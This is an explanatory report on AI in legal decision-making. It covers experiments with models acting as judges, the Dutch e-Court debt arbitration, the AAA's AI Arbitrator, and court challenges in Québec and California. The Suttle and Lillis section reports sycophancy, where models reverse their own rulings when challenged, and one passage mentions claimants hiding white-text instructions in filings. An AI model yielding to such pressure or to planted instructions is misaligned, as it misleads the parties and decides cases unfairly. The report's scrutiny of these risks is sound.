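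Using judges as the measure creates another problem when they disagree. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. Every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and the article suggests that well-instructed models can sentence more accurately. But this test rewards any sentence near the middle. If three judges choose four, six and eight years, they are on average 1.3 years away from their own mean. A program that answers "seven years" every time, whatever the facts of the case, is only one year away. The models' consistency is an advantage, since two people who did the same thing should get similar sentences, but consistent sentences can still be wrong.

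### When the order of the parties changes the winner

Researchers can test for some failures without knowing the right answer, by changing something that should not affect the decision. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) did this with 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as the judge, some of them using the same model with different settings.

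Swapping the order of the two parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the rulings, depending on the set-up. The large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1) changed 11% to 18% of their rulings. A small GPT model at its lowest reasoning setting changed 58%, more than the 50% expected if each ruling were decided by a coin toss.

Some of these rulings would have changed even without the swap. When the researchers left out the arguments, GPT-5.1 at its low setting gave its usual answer 89% of the time, so two identical runs would differ in at least 11% of cases. Swapping the order of the parties changed 14% of its rulings, so the order may have had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more time to think gave its usual answer 97% of the time, but the swap changed 18% of its rulings, so the order probably did matter for that model.

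The quality of the advocacy also affected who won. Each advocate model argued randomly assigned sides, so it should have won about half the time if only the merits counted. With the large commercial models as judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of cases. A judge should respond to a better argument, and Suttle and Lillis found that the legal content explained part of the effect, since advocates did slightly better when they knew which arguments the real lawyers had used. But if Tom can afford better software than Priya, he could win for reasons unrelated to her floor.

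In undefended claims, only one side argues. Suttle and Lillis imitated this by asking each model to decide from the facts alone, then giving it an argument for the opposite result. The large commercial models changed their decisions in 7% to 19% of cases, and the others in 29% to 93%. All the models with freely downloadable weights switched in more than 70%. Courts may prefer such models because they can run them on their own computers and keep the files confidential. Newer ones may resist such arguments better, but a court should test that before letting one read thousands of creditors' claims with no reply from the debtor.

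Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also more easily swayed when the prompt included its own earlier ruling. An argument against that ruling then changed the result in 55% or 66% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 11% or 18% when the prompt left the ruling out. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. This would be a serious problem for a tribunal that showed the parties a provisional AI ruling and invited comments, because whoever complained would have a good chance of winning.

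A simpler test is to run the same case again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three 2024 models on 500 US appeals that had split the judges, running each case 20 times per model with the settings that should reduce randomness most. Claude 3.5 named different winners in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. This measure is strict, since one differing answer in 20 makes a case count as unstable, and the models are now old. The more lasting finding is that a legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. A party who received only one of the two rulings could not tell that the model sometimes ruled the other way.

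Taking a majority vote among several models may not help much. The three models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers but with the court on only 46% to 54%. They may have learned from similar material, or the summaries may have favored one side in each case. Either would make the models more likely to share the same errors.

Both experiments deliberately used cases that divide experts. A model would probably be steadier in a dispute over an unpaid phone bill, though these results can't show by how much. Neither experiment tested cruder manipulation, such as a claimant hiding an instruction to the model in a filing by using white text on a white page. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment argued openly, so a court would have to test for hidden instructions separately.

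### The Polish exam

A written judgment tells the losing party why they lost, and it might also help a court spot bad AI rulings. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write one. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, took the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, and the official examiners marked their answers.

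On the written judgment, GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and the pass mark was 50. None of them earned any points for their use of legal provisions. The examiners said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." The exam mainly rewards reasoning, so the scores do not measure how often the models would decide cases correctly. The examiners thought Claude, for example, had largely reached the right result but for bad reasons.

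The same models did far better on formal requirements. The researchers tested them on 101 cases, most of them real, and GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time on average. It always found the date of the appeal, and it found the fee paid in 98% of cases, the fee due in 96% and the start of the time limit in 97%. The model only extracted the facts, while ordinary code calculated the deadline and chose the standard sentences for that part of the judgment. Even the 97% figure calls for some caution, because only 4% of the appeals were late, so mistakes about the start date were almost as common as the late appeals the check was meant to find.

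GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both date from spring 2025, and newer models would probably write a much better judgment. The 2026 experiments set different tasks, so they don't show how much better, but they do give a reason not to rely on good writing. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people scored AI analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases. Across 60 answers, the thoroughness of the analysis had almost no relation to whether the model had predicted the court's decision (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). The study was small, but it suggests that a supervisor who skims AI judgments and sends back the thin ones would miss many of the wrong ones.

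Having another model do the marking doesn't solve this. GPT-4o gave the three failed Polish judgments between 85 and 90 points, and it marked Bielik's almost the same as the others, although the examiners considered it hopeless. In the human rights study, three AI markers ranked the answers consistently but differed from human judgement in a similar way.

### Which questions to hand over

The evidence for delegation is strongest for dates. A model can find them in the documents, ordinary code can do the counting, and anyone can check the answer against the page. The case for delegating sums is similar when they follow a fixed rule, such as the Polish fee table. The experiments did not test anything as complicated as interest on a debt with several part-payments, but a court has no reason to use a language model for that arithmetic when a conventional program can do it.

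The results also support letting AI check whether a required document is present, as long as the court decides what to do when it is missing. The Polish program treated a formal requirement as met if the case description didn't mention it. That was sensible in an exam, where the description includes what matters, but in a debt court it would let through the claims that lack a contract. It is harder to judge whether a document proves what the creditor says it does, as the chain-of-ownership errors in Los Angeles showed.

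Models may also be able to settle disputes about public facts. Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events. When users dispute an outcome, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced models with access to public information closely matched the final results. But there is no public record of whether Tom promised to redo the floor, as there is of whether an election took place.

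The experiments provide almost no support for delegating credibility judgments to AI, mainly because they rarely tested this ability. A model that is given a short summary of the facts doesn't have to decide which witness is lying. AI might turn out to be good at judging credibility, but to find out, a court would need a test with conflicting statements and some independent way of knowing who was telling the truth.

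The evidence on fairness is more discouraging, since the result could depend on the model, its version or a line in its instructions. Human judges vary too, and two people who both want a quick and cheap ruling might reasonably accept that risk. Unless both agree, Posner's preference for a human in close cases seems right: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." In Leila's case, software could establish that her letter arrived a day late, and a person would decide whether that should cost her €480.

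## The Netherlands: e-Court's automated debt arbitration

e-Court, a private Dutch arbitration body, decided claims over unpaid bills, largely by software and mostly for health insurers. Like other arbitrators, it got its power to decide from the parties' agreement, and that consent might seem to answer many of the objections to machine decisions. Public courts made its awards enforceable. Although every enforceable award had passed both an arbitrator and a judge, it is doubtful whether either examined the claim.

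### Looking for consent

e-Court's founder, the former commercial lawyer Henriëtte Nakad, promised a decision within eight weeks and considerable savings, the Dutch legal news site Advocatie reported at the launch. The justice ministry and the Council for the Judiciary, which represents the courts, immediately criticised the plan. Nakad replied that the plan was entirely legal under Dutch law.

A creditor in the Netherlands needs a judge's permission to enforce an arbitral award, and in October 2011 judges in Almelo and Zutphen refused it for e-Court awards. The claimants were the phone company T-Mobile and a water company, and neither debtor had responded. According to Advocatie, the companies' terms did not mention arbitration, so the only sign of consent was that the debtors had not reacted when the companies announced the arbitration. The judges did not accept this as agreement. e-Court's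 rules also allowed only the claimant to ask for an oral hearing and did not explain how someone without an internet connection could reply.

The court's check worked that time. e-Court changed its rules after talks with the government, and its later cases generally relied on a clause in the creditor's standard terms. A 2015 law then gave electronic arbitration an explicit legal basis. By January 2018, 94% of Dutch health insurers had the clause in their terms, by e-Court's own count. In *Online Dispute Resolution*, van Gelder cites a 2014 article that put the number of legal relationships with such a clause at more than eight million.

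### What happened to a €600 bill

Suppose Daan has not paid his health insurer €600. The insurer sends his case to e-Court in a bundle with many others, and a bailiff delivers a summons. Daan has a month to choose the public court instead. If he does not, he can defend himself in two written rounds through an online case file. He can send his papers by post if he has no internet access, but the deadlines stay the same. If he never responds, e-Court issues an award and the insurer asks a judge for permission to enforce it. *The robot judge of e-Court* (de Ruiter, 2018) reported from a debate at the University of Amsterdam that e-Court almost always allowed the claims because most debtors did not respond.

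Nobody outside e-Court seems to know exactly how many cases it handled. It refused to give the government a figure because it considered the number commercially sensitive, and the courts could not supply one because they did not register the outcomes. Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, could only report figures from the insurers that used e-Court, each of which had sent it between 6,500 and more than 20,000 cases in 2017, according to Groothuizen, Dijkstra and Dekker (2018), in *Vragen van de leden Groothuizen en Pia Dijkstra (beiden D66)*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers. Some of those cases were settled before any award.

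It is also unclear what the software checked. It managed the deadlines, and e-Court told the minister that the software could not open a case before the month was over. Welfare-rights advisers who had studied e-Court described the decision itself as fully automatic. But in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018), a letter to the lower house of parliament, Dekker admitted that he did not know how far e-Court looked for unfair contract terms or excessive collection charges. There is no public evidence that the software compared a claim with the customer's policy or payments.

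e-Court required its arbitrators to have a university degree and at least 15 years of relevant experience, and some were former judges. One arbitrator, Blokland, reportedly told journalists that he did not check whether the documents were correct, never spoke to the parties and signed the awards without looking at them. Two members of parliament included his remarks in their questions to the minister, Dekker (Van Nispen, Van Dijk and Dekker, 2018, *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk (beiden SP)*). Dekker replied with general concerns about automation and neither confirmed nor disputed the account. If the other arbitrators worked the same way, which one arbitrator's remarks cannot establish, e-Court's delegation was formally grade 2, where a human decides, but much closer to grade 3 in practice.

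e-Court might have been able to afford to read the files. Spending ten minutes on each of 20,000 cases a year would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. The fees for those cases, at €85 each, would total €1.7 million.

### Who paid

The creditor paid the fee in advance, and a debtor who lost had to reimburse it, as in an ordinary court. Van Gelder compared the 2018 fees:

| Size of claim | e-Court, before VAT | Public court, for a company |
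|---|---|---|
| Under €500 | €85 | €119 |
| €500 to €5,000 | €85 | €476 |

The difference in fees is the best argument for e-Court. Its fee came to about €103 with VAT, so Daan would owe roughly €370 less in fees than if his insurer had sued him for the same €600. But an e-Court award, unlike an ordinary judgment, needs a judge's permission before it can be enforced. This costs extra, and van Gelder concludes that the public court was cheaper for claims below €500.

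Bailiffs also reportedly charged €133 to deliver the summons. The minister concluded that they could not pass any of this on to debtors, because summoning someone to private arbitration is not one of a bailiff's official tasks. The e-Court procedure was not clearly faster either. It guaranteed an award within eight weeks, whereas cases in the public court for small claims took six weeks on average in 2017.

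Van Nispen and other members of parliament asked why hundreds of debtors each had to pay full costs if a computer dealt with one insurer's cases together. Dekker replied that a separate charge was reasonable because every case has its own features and needs its own assessment. That would justify the charge if someone had assessed each case, but apparently no one did.

The insurers also decided whether e-Court got any work. Only they could bring claims, so a customer whose insurer refused to reimburse a hospital bill could not use the same cheap procedure against the insurer. Van Gelder saw a risk of a conflict of interest, because an arbitration body that often rejected claims might lose the insurers' business. e-Court denied that it depended financially on the insurers, and there is no published evidence that an arbitrator ever favoured an insurer for this reason.

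### Was the month a real choice?

Dutch law allows an arbitration clause in consumer terms only if the customer gets at least a month, once the dispute has arisen, to choose the public court. The model clause in a presentation by e-Court (2018) followed this rule: it allowed the company to take unpaid invoices to e-Court and gave customers a month from the summons to opt for a judge. e-Court said it explained this right in its summons, on its website and in its published rules.

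For someone who reads and understands the summons, this is a better form of consent than the one the judges rejected in 2011. But the journalists who investigated e-Court quoted the father of a debtor called Dennis, who had not understood from the letter that they could opt out of the procedure. "They pretend to be a real judge, but they aren't," he said. The government and e-Court had already agreed in 2012 that e-Court must be completely clear about its legal status, and in 2013 a state secretary had to ask it to keep to that agreement.

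Daan could hardly have avoided the arbitration clause by choosing another insurer, because basic health insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands and almost every insurer had the clause. He had far less choice than two companies that negotiate an arbitration agreement.

Even a well-informed debtor had a reason not to opt out. If Daan chose the public court and lost, he could have to reimburse a €476 fee instead of about €103. Staying with e-Court made sense for a debtor who knew he owed the €600 and wanted to keep costs down, but the extra €370 or so penalized one who thought the bill was wrong, couldn't prove it, and wanted a judge to decide.

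The journalists also described a case in which the debtor owed the cost of the summons after two weeks and the procedure began after three. Dekker considered this a breach of the clause, while e-Court said its software prevented an early start. Both could be right if the software counted from the wrong date, but no one seems to have published the records needed to check this.

When Daan did not answer within the month, he lost the option of going to the public court, and when he still did not answer after that, he lost the case. A German debtor who stays silent at least does not have his case moved from the court to a private body that his creditor selected. If Daan never opened the summons, he did not decide to give up the public court or to leave the claim uncontested. The most useful evidence would be the share of debtors who chose the public court. A share close to zero would suggest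 that few of them understood the choice or could afford it. e-Court does not appear to have published this figure.

### The investigation and the halt

In January 2018 Karlijn Kuijpers, Thomas Muntz and Tim Staal, journalists from the investigative platform Investico, published their findings in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and with the television programme *Nieuwsuur*. The debt-collection company Straetus summarised the findings on its website. The journalists reported that an IT system mass-produced tens of thousands of judgments a year and that no outsider could see how it worked. They argued that companies were privatising the courts by stealth. "Judgments to order", a report by the welfare-rights advisers, made similar complaints.

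The journalists also criticised the public courts, reporting that the court in Almelo approved e-Court's awards after only a quick check, contrary to national advice. Almelo was one of the two courts that had refused permission in 2011, and had since become part of the Overijssel court, which received most of e-Court's awards.

Early in 2018 the courts stopped giving permission to enforce e-Court's awards. Without it the awards were of little use to insurers, and e-Court ceased operating. In response to the charge of secrecy, e-Court promised to publish its awards and its list of arbitrators. By April it had told the minister that the awards were on its website and that interested parties could request the list. Dekker pointed out that the law does not require arbitration to be public. Confidentiality makes sense when two companies want to protect business secrets, but it is harder to justify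 for thousands of similar claims against consumers. Van Gelder recommended openness for that reason.

In his letter, Dekker welcomed quick and affordable ways to settle disputes and thought e-Court could contribute, provided it met the legal requirements. The judiciary planned a test case to settle a dispute over how closely the law required judges to examine e-Court's awards. e-Court would submit an award to the Overijssel court, which would then put the question to the Supreme Court.

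Kathalijne Buitenweg of the Green Left party did not want to wait and proposed a motion that another member of parliament, Maarten Groothuizen, understood as asking the government to instruct judges. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, Groothuizen shared the concerns about e-Court but objected that only legislation should instruct judges. The judiciary also commissioned a study of its own debt procedures. De Rechtspraak's *Incassozaken* (2018) examined, among other things, why bailiffs and frequent claimants had gone outside the courts.

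*Geschillen als handelswaar* (Bauw, 2018) reports that e-Court was still idle in November 2018, waiting for the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether the test case produced a ruling, or whether e-Court has decided any consumer debts since.

### Two reviewers, each able to rely on the other

Daan's insurer needed signatures from both an arbitrator and a judge. Asking who was responsible for each check shows the problem most clearly.

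| Question | Who had to check | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Does Daan owe €600? | Arbitrator | One arbitrator reportedly signed awards unseen |
| Did he get the full month? | Arbitrator | e-Court relied on its software; journalists described an early start |
| Is the arbitration clause valid? | Judge | Judges disagreed on how closely to look |
| Are the other terms and the collection charges lawful? | Both | Unknown for e-Court; reportedly a quick check in Almelo |

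Under Dutch law, the judge makes only a "summary" examination of an award, looking for serious faults, such as a failure to hear both sides, without deciding the case again. This is reasonable in an ordinary arbitration, where both parties have argued before someone they agreed on and the loser will complain if something went wrong. At e-Court the debtor had usually not taken part, so most cases lacked the safeguards that justify a light check.

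An arbitrator could still sign quickly, believing that a judge would stop anything unlawful. The judge received an award signed by an experienced lawyer and could assume that the lawyer had studied the claim. The minister divided the work in much the same way in his replies to Van Nispen and colleagues. He left the month to the arbitrator, and when asked whether debtors had the same protection as in a public court, he pointed to the judge's review.

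Dekker did accept that judges must look for unfair terms and unlawful collection charges even when the debtor stays silent, in line with the European rulings that also caused problems for Estonia's courts. A stricter judge could therefore have struck out an illegal charge. But no judge doing a summary check would have discovered that Daan had already paid, because only the arbitrator could review that fact, the most basic one in the case.

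Where the arbitrator and the judge were both responsible for checking awards, a second reviewer could even have made things worse, because each might have relied on the other. Suppose 1,000 awards include an unlawful charge. If both review carefully and independently, and each catches half of the bad awards that reach them, 250 remain. If each trusts the other and catches only a tenth, 810 remain. A single reviewer who knew that nobody else would look, and who caught half, would leave 500.

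These numbers are invented, and there is no published audit of e-Court's awards to supply real ones. Most of the people it ruled against may well have owed the money. But a German payment order includes a warning that nobody has checked the claim. Daan would have received an award with an arbitrator's name on it and a court's permission to enforce it, and would reasonably have concluded that two lawyers had looked at his case.

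## AI in arbitration: the AAA's system and two challenged awards

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has administered more than eight million disputes since 1926, uses AI only if both sides agree to it. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a debtor could end up before e-Court by not answering a letter. The AAA's system, the AI Arbitrator, drafts the award, and a human arbitrator then revises and signs it, so this is nominally grade 2 delegation.

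The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association has since added commercial disputes. Feiner reported in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that the software is built on OpenAI's models, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the association trained it on more than 1,500 past awards.

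Other arbitrators may use AI without telling anyone. In two recent cases, one in Québec and one in California, the losing side accused an arbitrator of doing so and asked a court to annul the award.

### From opting in to a signed award

Suppose Nadia tiled 12 bathrooms for a building contractor in Ohio, who still owes her $18,000. The contractor says she finished 20 days late and deducts $300 for each day, which leaves her $12,000. Nadia has an email in which the site manager gave her 15 extra days. If the email counts, she was only five days late and should get $16,500.

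**Opting in.** Nadia files her claim online and pays $2,500. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor then has ten working days to agree to the AI procedure. If he refuses, she gets her money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it. If he doesn't respond, the timetable for the AI procedure never starts. The first version, *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), was less clear because it started the timetable once the contractor had responded or the deadline had passed, so a reader could have taken silence as agreement.

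This step keeps out people who never received the claim, who are the main worry with default judgments. It also keeps out almost all the undefended debt claims that fill the courts. Once the contractor has agreed, however, the case will continue even if he stops taking part.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says parties can also agree to opt in before a dispute arises. The rules do not specify whether a clause in Nadia's contract would remove the need for a new agreement once there is a dispute. If it did, opting in could become part of the standard terms.

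Both sides upload their arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises each side's submission, and that side confirms or corrects the summary. Nadia would probably notice if the summary left out the site manager's email, because she knows it exists and has $4,500 at stake. But she might have forgotten to upload it. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit, and the rules include no step for either to ask for more.

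The AI then produces a timeline, an account of each side's position and a list of the key issues. Both parties can comment on these, and the human arbitrator receives their comments. This is a good way to catch a wrong date or a missing argument, but it is less reliable for legal questions. Suppose the contract allows deductions only if the contractor complains in writing within a week, and he never did. If the AI leaves this requirement off its list, a lawyer would probably object, but Nadia may not know the issue exists.

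Bridget McCormack, who runs the association and used to be chief justice of Michigan, told Feiner that parties like this stage because it makes them feel heard. Feiner also describes a 2022 study in which people thought a hearing before an AI judge was fairer than no hearing, though they preferred human judges. A party can feel heard and still receive a wrong award, so satisfaction with the summaries would be weak evidence that the decisions are correct.

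The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's list, and a party can object to the choice, for instance because of a conflict of interest. The arbitrator goes through the key issues on a series of screens and approves or edits each one. Mistakes are easy to fix at this stage. If the arbitrator adds the missing question about written complaints, the AI will analyse it along with the others. An arbitrator who notices the omission only in the finished draft has to rewrite part of the award.

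**Drafting and signing.** The AI analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis. The AI then drafts an award with reasons, drawing on handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they assess a case. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft and click through to the original documents, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). The award is due within five working days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

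### The parties never see the draft

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service's web page, states that neither side sees the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. Nadia can therefore correct the facts that go into the analysis but not the analysis itself.

Suppose the AI summarises the email correctly but concludes that the site manager had no authority to change the deadline. Nadia could answer that he had extended it twice before and the contractor had accepted this. But she first learns that his authority was in doubt when the award arrives. She then has ten working days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The arbitrator could fix an award that said five times $300 is $15,000, but not a mistake about the site manager's authority, even though it costs Nadia $4,500.

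Ordinary arbitrators don't usually show the parties a draft either, and doing so would invite the losing side to reargue the whole case. But an ordinary arbitrator forms a view from the file before writing. In the AAA's system, the arbitrator starts from an organised summary and a proposed answer, and is the only person who checks the reasoning.

The law firm KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns that human arbitrators may rely too much on the AI's analysis. The American Arbitration Association's commentary *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026) responds that arbitrators will know they are part of an important experiment and will be "extra vigilant". That is believable for the first 50 cases but less so for the five-thousandth. The students who showed automation bias in Los Angeles also knew they were in an experiment.

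Arbitrators who tested the system said they reviewed the case materials 30% to 50% faster, LawNext reported. Good organisation could explain this, because arbitrators would spend less time matching invoices to the work they cover. They may also have read less, and the reported times do not separate the two effects.

The association describes the arbitrator's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its website advertises "100% Human Judgment", but under its rules, which are closer to actual practice, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision".

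### Claimed savings and missing figures

The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI Arbitrator resolves cases 20% to 25% faster and 35% to 45% more cheaply than ordinary documents-only arbitration. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the association published on 13 October 2025, attributed these figures to "early testing". They cannot have come from real cases, because the system launched three weeks later. The association now attributes similar figures to "early results".

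The claims about time are also inconsistent. According to Feiner, the association says a human arbitrator typically needs 60 to 75 days for such a case and projects 30 to 45 days with AI. That is a reduction of at least 40%, comparing the low ends of the two ranges with each other and the high ends likewise. The other claim, a reduction of 20% to 25%, would mean about 45 to 60 days.

Even this may be hard to achieve under the rules. Nadia's contractor has ten working days to agree and respond. She then has ten for her submission, he has ten for his, and she has ten to reply. With five more for the award, the case can take nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries. The parties may file early, and the association may start counting the days later. But most of the time is spent waiting for the parties, which faster drafting can't shorten.

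The fee is also high for low-stakes claims. It covers the association's costs and the arbitrator's pay, and the arbitrator may order the loser to pay it. It may be reasonable for Nadia's $18,000, but it would be far too high for a $900 phone bill.

Quinn Emanuel reported that as of March 2026 the AI Arbitrator had not produced any awards, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, and someone who owes money and has no defence gains little from a faster decision. The association has since extended the service to commercial cases and updated the software, but it does not appear to have published how many awards have followed, so it is unclear how many cases the "early results" are based on.

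The AAA does not seem to have published how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts. It should be able to find out, because LawNext reports that arbitrators' edits feed back into the system to improve it. The law firm Travers Smith suggested that parties would want to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case.

The association told Feiner that human arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human arbitrator. This is encouraging, but equal rates of disagreement can hide a bias. Suppose two human arbitrators would disagree about 20 of 100 cases, with the first favouring the contractor in ten of them and the subcontractor in the other ten. An AI might also disagree with a human arbitrator in 20 cases but favour the contractor in all of them.

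A low rate of edits would also be ambiguous, because the drafts may be very good or the arbitrators may be signing whatever they receive. The association could tell the difference by having some arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing a draft.

The AI Arbitrator has a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, that gives one party a non-binding prediction based on that party's submission alone. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* recommends it for planning and settlement talks. Quinn Emanuel says the simulator uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A contractor who could run it repeatedly might try ten versions of his argument and file the one with the most favorable prediction. It is unclear whether the association limits repeated use, but the experiments with AI judges suggest that this tactic could work.

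### Québec: an award built on invented cases

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026 QCCS 1360), the Superior Court of Québec annulled an award because the arbitrator had apparently let AI make part of the decision. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court appears to have annulled an award written by AI before this one.

Osman, a company that runs housing for adults who need care, wanted about C$1.2 million in retroactive payments from the public health authority, which refused in 2021. Under their agreement, Osman or its trade association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but ARIHQ gave notice nearly three years later. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

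The arbitrator's analysis cited five authorities that did not exist: three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award. It also cited a real labour tribunal decision that did not support his point. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that his analysis cited no other authorities. The other citations in the award repeated what the parties had given him.

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award was wrong in law, because Québec does not let a contract shorten the three-year limit for suing. The court rejected this argument because an application to annul an award is not an appeal, so a judge cannot set the award aside merely because the arbitrator misread the law. The court added that the 90-day rule was valid anyway.

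The challengers succeeded with their second argument, that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The court reasoned that parties choose an arbitrator for qualities such as experience and legal knowledge, and are entitled to a decision from that person. The arbitrator must also be responsible for the written reasons, because they help show that the arbitrator considered the arguments. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, partly so that the award reflects their own opinion.

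None of this prohibits AI. Arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and translators and try out ideas on colleagues, and the court accepted that AI can also help in legal work. But an arbitrator may not let someone or something else take over the reasoning and the writing. The court concluded that this had probably happened, because the invented cases were central to the analysis and the arbitrator had evidently not checked them.

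The court then asked whether the fault was serious enough to annul the award. It said a false citation would not always justify annulment, for instance if it could not have affected the result. Here, a party could reasonably think the arbitrator might have changed his mind if he had looked up the cases. The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

The new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again, since the court itself considered the 90-day rule valid. The inference that the original arbitrator delegated his decision is also uncertain, because he may have made up his mind first and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be careless, but not quite delegation. Still, a party that has lost a C$1.2 million claim can reasonably expect the reasons to cite real cases.

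The Québec ruling makes a party's remedy depend on how a mistake arose. If the arbitrator had misread three real cases without any help, the award would have stood. An award from the AAA's system would probably also stand if the AI misread the cases and the arbitrator missed the error, because the parties had agreed to an AI draft and a human review. The ruling protects people whose arbitrator broke the agreement, but it would not help Nadia if everyone followed the rules and the answer was wrong.

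It also depends on the arbitrator leaving evidence. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. Better models invent fewer cases, so an arbitrator who delegates the entire decision may soon leave no sign of it in the text. The most useful evidence would then be a record of what the AI drafted, what the arbitrator changed and how long this took.

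Parties to an AAA case may have trouble getting such a record. They agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. They can ask for copies of documents, but the association decides which ones are confidential.

### California: a challenge below $75,000

The court in *LaPaglia v. Valve* did not rule on the question of AI. James LaPaglia, who used the gaming platform Steam and had developed games for it, accused its owner, Valve, of anticompetitive practices. The case went to ordinary arbitration at the AAA, before the AI Arbitrator existed, and he lost. Reynolds reports in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final written arguments.

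LaPaglia asked a federal court to annul the award, alleging that the arbitrator had delegated his job to AI. The award contained claims about the games industry that neither side had made, including one about horror elements on Roblox, a platform for children. LaPaglia also said the arbitrator had mentioned that he had used ChatGPT for writing and that he wanted to finish before a trip. A clerk working for LaPaglia's lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a human had written the paragraph about Roblox, and its answer suggested that AI had.

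Most of this is weak evidence that the arbitrator used AI. Chatbots are poor judges of who wrote a text, and a human in a hurry can add facts that nobody mentioned. Valve replied that there was no proof the arbitrator had used AI. It also pointed out that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had recently been punished for citing cases that AI had made up. The claims from outside the record are more troubling, whoever wrote them, because LaPaglia had no chance to dispute them.

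The court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction. The dispute raised no question of federal law, and without one, a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* notes that the judge did not comment on who had used AI or whether that would have been acceptable.

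State courts can still hear challenges to awards below the limit, but going to court costs money whatever the size of the claim. If a challenge costs $10,000 in legal fees and has a 20% chance of success, it makes sense for Osman, who has more than a million dollars at stake, but not for Nadia, who would only be getting a chance at another try for $4,500.

American courts also have very little power to correct an award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, they can annul one if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but they generally cannot examine the reasoning. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that he doubts an invented citation alone would be enough to annul an award. The award that failed in Québec might have survived in the United States.

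Small cases may therefore get the least review, although AI saves the most in them relative to the sum at stake. An institution that wants to automate them can't count on courts to find its mistakes. Because arbitration is confidential, other losing parties may never learn that the same mistake also cost them money.

### Would courts enforce an award made by AI alone?

A human signs each award from the AAA's system, which makes a court more likely to enforce it, though KJK describes enforceability as largely untested. Enforcement is much more doubtful for an award that no human reviewed (grade 4 delegation).

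Supporters rely on the parties' consent. The Federal Arbitration Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and the law professor Amy Schmitz asked in Bloomberg Government whether this would cover an agreement to accept an AI-assisted decision. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the ARIHQ case, goes further and argues that parties may delegate some or all of the decision to an AI system, for example to save money. On this view, the Québec arbitrator's mistake was to change what the parties had agreed to without asking them. If they had chosen AI from the start, a court that annulled the award would be ignoring their agreement.

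The same argument can work across borders, because the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign awards, lets a court refuse to enforce an award if the arbitration did not follow the parties' agreement. Wolters Kluwer points out that the Québec provision closely resembles this rule. Secret use of AI might give a court this ground for refusal, but the use of an AI that both sides had chosen would not.

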